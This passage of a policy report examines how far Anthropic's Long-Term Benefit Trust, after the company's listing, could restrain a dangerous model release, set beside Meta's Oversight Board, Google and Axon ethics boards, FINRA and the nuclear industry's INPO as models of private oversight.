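Anthropic says the Trust selects directors and advises the board and executives. Outsiders can follow only the appointments. The Trust reportedly advised the company on Mythos, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic released it only to selected organisations. This is the best sign so far that executives consult the trustees on decisions about dangerous models, but it is weak evidence of power, because nothing suggests that the trustees talked management out of a general release. No public evidence shows that the Trust has ever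 removed a director or prevailed over an unwilling chief executive.

### The founders' vote and the employees' vote

Anthropic reorganised its shares for the listing. The table, which draws on Lichtenberg and on the prospectus, shows who now holds what.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own many | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
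| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything that stockholders decide, including the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. Before the listing, preferred stockholders chose one of those three directors. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, a founder can give away 98 per cent of his or her stock and still have a say in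 how the share is voted.

The founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. At the time of the filing, each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion before any donations, or about $400 million after the pledged donations. They may well care more about the mission than about the money, but their financial position is still very different from that of the trustees.

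Founders cannot vote on the Trust's four directors, but the company has a check on one of them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, one is a "designated" director. If the Trust wants to appoint this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to an employee vote.

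The Trust can fill three board seats freely and the founders fill three, so whoever has the designated director's support has the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Under this rule, they cannot install their own director in the designated seat, but they can keep an incumbent the trustees want to remove, which would often be enough to overrule the Trust.

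Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder can choose most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. The Trust's control of the board therefore legally allows an executive to sit on the committee that may contest the Trust's choice.

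A decent argument for giving employees this vote is that a formal ballot at least lets trustees make their case before anyone resigns. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave, without having seen most of the evidence. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares as a planned tie-breaker. But the employees work for the executives the trustees are trying to restrain, and many own stock whose price they can now look up at any time.

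### How the Trust could be changed or ended

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and made it possible to revise. It expected most changes to come by agreement between the trustees and the board, or between the trustees and the other stockholders. It included "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers against the trustees' wishes. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, but the announcement doesn't give the percentages.

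For the next three years, critics could only guess how secure the Trust was. The certificate of incorporation allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities in several other classes. Loops therefore inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust over its objections must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have bound the Trust to choose directors in a certain way. As late as 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the Trust's rules.

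The failsafe worried people because it lets a supermajority of investors terminate the Trust. An activist fund could buy enough Anthropic stock to reach that supermajority with help from large holders such as Amazon and Google. It could then end the Trust, install managers who care only about profit, and sell once the share price rose. Hart and Zingales described this takeover route to amoral drift. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but had this same weakness.

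That threshold applied to the company before its listing. Public investors now have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting stock. A fund that bought every Class A share on the market therefore still could not outvote the founders if they voted together. The Class T share has no expiry date. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement among several parties. The prospectus also disclosed much that had been obscure, including who votes on what and how long the founders' control lasts.

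The listing has protected the Trust from investors by making it more dependent on seven founders. This is probably a good arrangement while the founders believe in the mission, but it is less clearly good if the trustees and founders end up in a dispute, which is the situation the Trust would most need to survive.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so that no outsider can replace most of the board in a single election. KSL reports that the filing also provides for the loss of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone indifferent to the mission acquired that share, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

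### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a new model in two weeks. The model's test results frighten the trustees, but Dario Amodei has seen the same results and thinks the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees would first ask for more information and a delay, which might take a day or two. That could well be enough, because Amodei has warned about AI's dangers for years and a public resignation by a former Federal Reserve chairman would embarrass a newly listed company. But the trustees cannot order him to wait. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and setting strategy. The protective rights that Anthropic set out in 2023 entitled the Trust to notice, although The Wall Street Journal described it as able to block important decisions.

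If Amodei refuses, the trustees must turn to the directors. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. But Delaware law gives a company's board general authority over its business, so a majority of the directors could take the decision away from the chief executive. Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing and would be natural people to raise the question with the other directors.

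The table assumes that the three directors elected by the founders side with Amodei.

| The Trust's directors | Vote on stopping the release | What the trustees still need |
|---|---|---|
| All four want to stop it | 4 to 3 in favour | Nothing |
| Three want to stop it and one seat is empty | 3 to 3 | A new director |
| Three want to stop it and one does not | 3 to 4 against | To replace one director |
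| Two want to stop it and two do not | 2 to 5 against | To replace both |

If the board already agrees with the trustees, it could meet and act within a day. Otherwise, the trustees need new directors. Sacking a director who disagrees would only produce a tie, which Amodei would have broken in favour of release under the rule in force before the listing. The trustees must therefore have a successor ready who understands the company well enough to vote against its chief executive in the first week. They might manage this in several days if they already have a candidate in mind, but the search to replace Kreps had already lasted about five months by late October.

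If the director who disagrees holds the designated seat, Daniela Amodei's nominating committee could send the removal to a vote of employees, because honest disagreement about a model is not misconduct and the removal would be without cause. Organising a fair ballot across a large company would probably take at least several days, and more likely weeks, so the model could be on sale before the votes are counted.

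New directors would also have to form their own judgement rather than act as delegates. They would follow the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations, without the exception for safety questions found in OpenAI's settlement. A director who honestly thought the risk was small and the commercial loss large could let the release go ahead.

If the trustees win the vote and Amodei still refuses to comply, the board can dismiss him as chief executive, but the founders' votes can keep him on as a director, and his successor would need the cooperation of a staff who had joined to work for him. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within days.

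The trustees' effort could still be useful if it came too late to stop a model's launch. Customers reach Anthropic's models through computers that the company or its cloud partners operate, so a new board majority could withdraw a model after launch, though it could not undo what people had already done with it.

Delay helps management because the launch goes ahead unless someone gathers four votes in time to stop it. A licensing law would give that advantage to the regulator, since a company would have to wait for an answer before launching.

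### The promise to pause

For a time, trustees could hold management to a written promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched safeguards to what its models could do. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would pause training or delay release until they caught up. A trustee only had to ask whether the required safeguards were in place, without having to prove that a particular model was too dangerous.

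The first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 also allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total danger. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

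On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes some of the strictest measures only as industry-wide recommendations. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead.

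The reasoning deserves to be taken seriously. If only the most careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that stopped loses the revenue, researchers and advanced models it needs for safety work. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to decide that its newest model falls just short of it. A company may report more honestly under a policy that calls for frank reports than under one where an honest report leads to a shutdown.

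But every leading developer can make the same argument. Each would prefer that all of them slow down but expects to lose by slowing down alone, so none does. The promise was valuable because the company might have kept it even against its commercial interest. If the company will pause only when its rivals do, its trustees have much less to enforce.

OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training and its delay of Astra also suggest that short pauses are less damaging than the argument implies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a more difficult third quarter than OpenAI, partly because Astra was so impressive. One quarter is weak evidence, and a pause with no end date would be much harder to survive than a two-week one, but a company can evidently hold back a leading model for a while and stay competitive.

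Under the 2023 policy, the board had to consult the Trust before approving changes, but the Trust had no veto. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the Trust's directors were seven weeks short of becoming a majority of the board. No trustee is known to have objected in public. They may have agreed with Kaplan, as a thoughtful person might. Even so, the most important change to Anthropic's safety commitments happened without any visible involvement by the body that exists to protect its mission.

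Anthropic has since kept to the same position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but considers other limits on the pace of development pointless unless the whole industry adopts them. Dario Amodei has proposed legislation for the same reason. A promise that no company can realistically keep alone is a strong reason to have a regulator, and Anthropic comes close to saying so in its own explanation.

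### Rivals, suppliers and the share price

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its IPO and a private sale alongside it. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, a little above the offer price.

Anthropic has also made enormous commitments. Mowshowitz puts its obligations for computing at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate of sales, the obligations equal about twelve years of revenue:

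$$\frac{\$800\text{ billion}}{4 \times \$16.8\text{ billion}} \approx 11.9$$

The ratio means that Anthropic has to grow, though not that it is insolvent, since the payments are spread over years and the company expects to grow very fast. An executive who has ordered that much computing will find it hard to leave a finished model unsold.

Some of its suppliers have a direct interest in that growth. Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest on this financing compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. In October, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. It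 then bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing, and Zinner reports that this left another $10 billion of Google financing available, subject to conditions. Lending on these terms does not give Google or Broadcom a vote. But if a delayed model made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose financing as well as sales.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after the company missed a revenue target. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that she expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

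In the short run, Anthropic can afford to delay a model's release. Losing all its revenue for two months, at the third quarter's pace, would cost it about $11 billion, less than a tenth of what it raised in November. Holding back one model while the others stayed on sale would cost much less. Investors who disliked the decision could sell their shares but could not vote out the board. The greater risk is that a delay would weaken Anthropic's position against its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. If each advance speeds up the next in this way, a few lost months could be hard to make up, even with ample cash.

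No trustee can change that. The trustees can choose directors who will accept a loss of market share, but Anthropic's rivals would benefit from that loss.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics used to have three reasons to call the Trust powerless. Outsiders didn't know what supermajority could abolish it, its directors joined the board one at a time over two years, and Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise before they had a majority. Some of this has improved. The founders' votes now block a hostile takeover, and the public can see how the board seats work. The right to choose four directors also matters even if the trustees never use it in a dispute, because a director who wants to be re-elected has a reason to consider their views.

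Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The evidence supports him. The Trust's members know how to run institutions. They could carry out the ordinary duties of a good board, such as recognising a dishonest chief executive, insisting on proper accounts or looking for a successor to Dario Amodei, and they would have months to do so.

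To stop a particular model, the Trust would need technical staff who can question the company's test results, early warning of every planned release and the authority to make the company wait. Anthropic did not design the Trust to do this, and wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions about powerful AI. A fairly small change that would help is to let the trustees postpone any release by, say, thirty days while they consult experts and, if necessary, replace directors. Management would still run the business, but the Trust's power over board seats would have time to take effect before the model reached the public.

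## Meta's Oversight Board and Google's ethics councils

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, set up an Oversight Board that can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to obey. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who choose directors but cannot rule on individual decisions, the board has no say in who runs the company.

Facebook (now Meta) announced the board in 2018, amid anger over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives should not alone make consequential decisions about speech. The board has published rulings since January 2021, so there is much more evidence about its work than about that of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. The comparison with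 AI is limited because a wrong decision about a post usually does far less damage than one about a dangerous model.

### Who pays the judges

Meta pays for the board through a trust. The trust owns a company that employs the board's staff and signs contracts with its members, who numbered 21 in 2025. Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, which the Oversight Board described as irrevocable. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), members serve three-year terms for up to nine years, and the trustees can remove them only for breaking a code of conduct, not for how they rule.

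Meta had more influence over who joined the board. Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019) explains that the company would pick the co-chairs and then choose the other members with them. Sitting members now propose and vote on new ones, and the trustees formally appoint them. But because Meta appoints the trustees, Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* warned that the board's credibility also depended on the trust's independence.

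Meta's influence over the board's membership has probably faded as new members have replaced earlier ones, but it still has influence over the board's funding. It decides whether to refill the trust, using the trust's annual reports on the board's effectiveness. Meta cannot take money back to punish the board for a ruling, but members who want the board to survive still have to consider the next grant.

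Meta also controls most of the board's jurisdiction. It can rewrite the bylaws section on its own duties after consulting the board, as long as the trustees agree. Removing a power the board already has also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the board's members. The members can therefore stop Meta from reducing their powers, but they cannot extend them without Meta.

### Orders about posts, advice about rules

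A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta has 15 days to take the case to the Oversight Board. Meta can also refer cases it finds significant and difficult. A committee of board members selects a few cases, and a panel of five decides each ordinary one. At least one panellist must come from the region the post mainly affects. The panel can consult outside experts, and the full board reviews its draft decision.

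Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling within seven days unless that would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical means.

On broader matters, the board can only advise Meta. It may recommend that Meta change a rule or fix an algorithm, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject the recommendation. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on a general question, but that opinion is not binding either.

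Meta gave the board binding power over decisions that are easy to carry out. Restoring one post takes almost no effort, whereas changing a rule that applies to billions of posts may take months of engineering or anger a government. In an AI company, the equivalent of a single post might be one customer's suspended account. A decision to release a model affects everyone, so it is more like the policies that Meta kept under its own control.

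The Oversight Board's procedure is also too slow for emergencies, because most people who will ever see a post have usually seen it before the Board rules. The committee may take 90 days to select a case, and the panel aims to decide it within another 90. An expedited ruling takes at most 30 days, but Meta must refer the case or consent to the ruling.

The Oversight Board also cannot compel Meta to provide information. Meta may decline a request if it thinks the board does not reasonably need the information, or on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds. The board concedes in its five-year review that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

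### How often the board decides, and how often Meta listens

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, eight of which came from Meta, and 65 decisions. That is one decision for every 8,600 appeals or so:

$$\frac{558{,}235}{65} \approx 8{,}588$$

Supreme courts also turn away most applicants, because they choose cases that will settle a question for many others, so the small share of appeals the Oversight Board hears is less damning than it looks. But this approach works only if the lower levels follow the ruling, and Meta has promised to apply the Board's rulings to other posts only when they are identical.

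The board's influence over everyone else therefore depends on its recommendations. The table shows the status, as of August 2025, of the 317 recommendations the board had made since 2021, though the published categories add up to 315.

| What Meta had done | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carried it out in full, with published proof | 60 |
| Carried out part of it, with published proof | 47 |
| Reported progress | 89 |
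| Said it had done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Left it out of its answer or reframed it | 26 |

The five-year review says Meta has "implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The annual report's figure of 74 per cent includes unfinished work and things Meta says it was already doing. Published proof of full implementation exists for only 19 per cent, and of at least partial implementation for 34 per cent. Even so, 107 proven changes is a respectable result for advice that Meta is free to ignore.

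Some of the changes affected many people. Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they broke. It also revised its "cross-check" programme, which gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal and so left some harmful ones online for days. A whistleblower had revealed the programme, but the board's inquiry made its details public and led Meta to admit "a lack of governance". The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported clearing most of the review queue 96 per cent faster.

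In another case, the board persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", about people Meta had designated as dangerous. The board's analysts then found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. Because they compared two periods, they could not rule out that events in the news caused some of the increase, but they did not have to rely on Meta's account of it.

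### January 2025: Meta changes the rules

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on hate speech and reduced automated enforcement.

The board's co-chairs seem to have known about only part of this. In *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, Aswad, McConnell and colleagues welcomed the new approach to fact-checking, then added a note that Meta had announced further changes. By the next day, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt was "very concerned" about the effect on minorities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board frustrated with decision to kill moderation* (2025).

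Another co-chair, the Stanford law professor Michael McConnell, said of the hate-speech rules, "We did not know that they were going to be revising that standard." *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* (Hetzner, 2025) also quotes him as saying, in a personal capacity, that the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure".

The board learned of part of Meta's most important decision about speech in years from the announcement, even though Meta had created it to oversee such decisions. Meta broke no promise, because it had never agreed to consult the board before changing its policies. Reasonable people could also disagree about the change itself, and the co-chairs acknowledged that many American users had thought the fact-checkers biased.

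The board replied in April by ruling on 11 cases and making 17 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticises Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without saying whether it had studied their effect on human rights. The board asked for such a study, with a progress report every six months. It upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two videos about transgender people and two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. It ordered the removal of two anti-migrant posts and three that supported the 2024 riots in Britain. InnovationAus reported that Meta's spokesperson welcomed the rulings that left up or restored posts and did not mention the others.

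Meta still had to remove the five posts, since those rulings were binding. But a board that mainly applies a company's own rules loses much of its power when the company rewrites them. The Oversight Board is partly protected because it also applies international human rights standards. It decided the flag posts should stay up even though they broke one of Meta's rules. *Verfassungsblog's The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era (2025)* argues that the board nevertheless seems to be growing more tolerant of harmful speech. One batch of rulings is weak evidence for a trend, and the board was divided on several of them.

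The board had no say in whether Meta adopted Community Notes, but Meta later asked it where outside the United States to introduce the system. The advisory opinion, listed in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, recommends factors for deciding which countries to leave out. By September 2026 Meta planned to test the system in 16 Latin American countries.

### Less money and more AI in 2026

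Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly and might stop it after 2028. The sources said Meta was also referring fewer cases and that staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was looking for savings to help pay for AI data centres.

In May Meta committed enough money to keep the board running through 2028, a sum that heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts at $13 million. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* says the company also promised to keep referring difficult cases. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, but the board's annual report mentions only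 a single payment of $30 million.

The board could depend less on Meta if it also worked for other companies. It has taken steps towards this, but GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relays a report that Meta has so far declined to agree. No other platform had joined by the board's fifth anniversary.

AI takes up more of the board's work than it used to. Meta introduced labels for AI-generated content in 2024, after the board recommended them. In 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the board's first ruling on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement. In 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. That year it also ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied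 a young Muslim campaigner. The board has published a report on whether language models stifle political speech.

These rulings concern what people post rather than how Meta builds AI. Users can appeal decisions about posts, photos, videos and comments, so the release of a new Meta model is outside the board's ordinary jurisdiction. If someone used a model to produce a million deepfakes, the board could order Meta to remove only those in the cases it heard.

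In October 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for removing content linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). The board could publish its criticism and recommend repairs but could not order Meta to make them, so it could do little about a system that keeps making mistakes.

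The following month, Meta agreed to let users in the European Union report illegal content in two clicks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, says the agreement settled a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission had opened its investigation in 2024, so the process was slow, but it led to a change in the product itself.

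European law has not made individual appeals easy, however. Appeals Centre Europe is a private body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in a year. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, and it complains that they often fail to send it the content in question. Meta's own board has more power over a single post than Appeals Centre Europe has under EU law.

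### Google, DeepMind and Axon

Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI in March 2019 and abolished it about a week later. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) attributes the collapse to resistance to some of the members. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google had chosen the members without giving outsiders a say. The council had not yet met and could only advise, so closing it was the easiest way to end the dispute.

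DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted a much stronger arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that its founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, perhaps through a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give up control of a laboratory it already owned and funded, whereas OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge before taking investors' money.

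DeepMind was left with internal review. Schuett and colleagues credit its Institutional Review Committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a committee can improve a decision, but it is not legally independent of the company.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that worked for about three years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine members resigned (out of eleven, by Schuett and colleagues' count), and Axon suspended the project. The resignations may have helped stop the drones, but they also effectively ended the board. Axon's next advisory council gives feedback on a limited number of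 products.

### Why one board lasted

In each case, the company either wrote the mandate or refused to grant one. Meta's mandate was narrow but precise enough that anyone could check whether the company had obeyed, by seeing whether a post was back online after seven days. A vague right to be consulted gives a board little power when an executive is in a hurry. Google's council had no ruling to enforce, and Axon could announce a product before consulting its board.

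Funding only partly explains which boards survived. Google's council and Axon's board did not collapse for lack of money. Meta's irrevocable payments did help its board survive the January 2025 dispute, because the company could not have closed it immediately by demanding the money back. Funding matters more over several years, when a company can let a board shrink without rejecting any of its rulings.

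The companies' freedom to ignore advice was decisive at Axon and in Meta's change of policy. But the value of a binding power depends on which decisions it covers. Meta's board is made up of outsiders, and its decisions are final only on small questions. OpenAI's safety committee has the far greater power to halt the release of a model, but nearly all its members also sit on the company's board.

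Meta's board explains its decisions much better than the AI companies' boards do. It publishes its reasons for each ruling, including those of dissenting members, so someone who thinks it was wrong about the apartheid flag can read the argument and answer it. Published reasons also make it embarrassing for Meta to refuse good advice, which may be why the company accepts so much of it. OpenAI's committee has published no findings about the attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders know little about Anthropic's trustees beyond their appointments.

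The Oversight Board also hears from people outside the company. A user who appeals can submit a statement, and more than 1,000 people and organisations commented on the April 2025 cases. It is hard to know how often a comment changed a ruling, but people who expect to be affected by an AI company's decision about a dangerous model have no comparable way to address its board.

An AI company could copy much of this. Its safety committee could publish a reasoned decision after every major release, with any dissents, and management could have 60 days to answer the committee's recommendations. These decisions might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Meta's board faces a similar problem with personal data, so Meta gets about three days to check certain rulings for private information before publication, but may not otherwise change their substance. An AI company could have the same limited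 right to remove dangerous technical details. Public comments would take too long for each release, but the committee could invite them on the standards it applies, months before a model is ready.

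## Private regulators of securities, nuclear power, chemicals and aircraft

Meta's Oversight Board, Google's council and Axon's ethics board each dealt with a single company, which had set the terms. Other private bodies supervise a whole industry, and some have done so for decades in fields where a failure can ruin or kill people. These bodies have a much longer record than any AI company's board.

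### FINRA and the limits of private power

Almost anyone who wants to run a brokerage in the United States, trading shares and bonds for customers, must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that the industry funds. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means it writes and enforces rules for its own industry. It works under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

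Compulsory membership gives FINRA most of its power. Its staff inspect brokers, and it can fine or expel them; an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes the controls on this power. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. The board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member.

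These controls do not guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held senior posts in FINRA's predecessor, and neither FINRA nor the SEC exposed him before he confessed in December 2008. The SEC had received detailed warnings, so his case counts against the public regulator at least as much as the private one. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, concludes from past financial crises that self-regulatory bodies are useful for limited tasks but are no substitute for public oversight.

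Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let a private body regulate only if the government supervises it. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, tested how much supervision this requires. FINRA sanctioned Alpine in 2022 for breaking its rules, according to National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024), and later tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a government body whose officers were improperly appointed.

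The district court rejected both challenges. It held that FINRA was private, so the constitutional rules on appointing officials did not apply, and that the SEC supervised it sufficiently because it could review every FINRA decision (Securities Lawyer 101, 2024). On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington partly disagreed in a two-to-one decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. A later review would have come too late, because Alpine would already have been out of the securities industry. Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that the judges left Alpine's main constitutional challenges undecided. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

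That year the Supreme Court also decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, about a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone subsidy fund. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advised the agency, which made the decisions itself. A private body may therefore draft rules, inspect firms and propose penalties, as long as a public authority makes the final decision. That authority may have to review the most severe penalties before they take effect. A private AI regulator would probably face this limit if it tried to shut a company out of the market. A court might let it hold back one model for a month without prior review, since that is much less drastic.

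### Nuclear power: private inspectors and a public threat

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 because they thought another accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Membership is voluntary, but Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

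INPO sends teams to watch operators at work, inspect the equipment and compare the plant with the industry's best practice. Some inspectors come from other utilities, so they know the work but have no reason to excuse their host's shortcuts. INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). At the end of a visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant. In the 1980s the scale ran from 1 (best) to 5. Joseph Rees's 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how INPO's president announced the ratings to a room full of chief executives, so the head of a poorly rated plant had to face his peers.

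The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant.

INPO's work at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much that matters. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that the president of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, passed to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's top executives. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The executives became defensive. INPO sent more letters, held private meetings and inspected earlier than usual. In late 1986 the rating rose to 4, the second-lowest.

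On 31 March 1987, some 27 months after INPO's first warning, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Control room operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's inspectors had correctly identified weak supervision and low standards, but they did not catch the sleeping. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, reported it to the NRC after complaints to management achieved nothing.

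The public regulator, the NRC, had been slow too. It had criticised the plant's management and, in June 1986, imposed a civil penalty of about $200,000. But it could also stop the plant from earning money by ordering it to shut down. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives the legal ground for the order, which was that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and the agency did not have to prove that an accident was about to happen.

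After the shutdown, the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, and INPO's opinion carried much more weight than before. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of directors that the company's approach to nuclear management had not changed. The company still refused at first to let INPO read its internal investigation. When Pate insisted, his staff learned that operators had played video games on shift and that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep.

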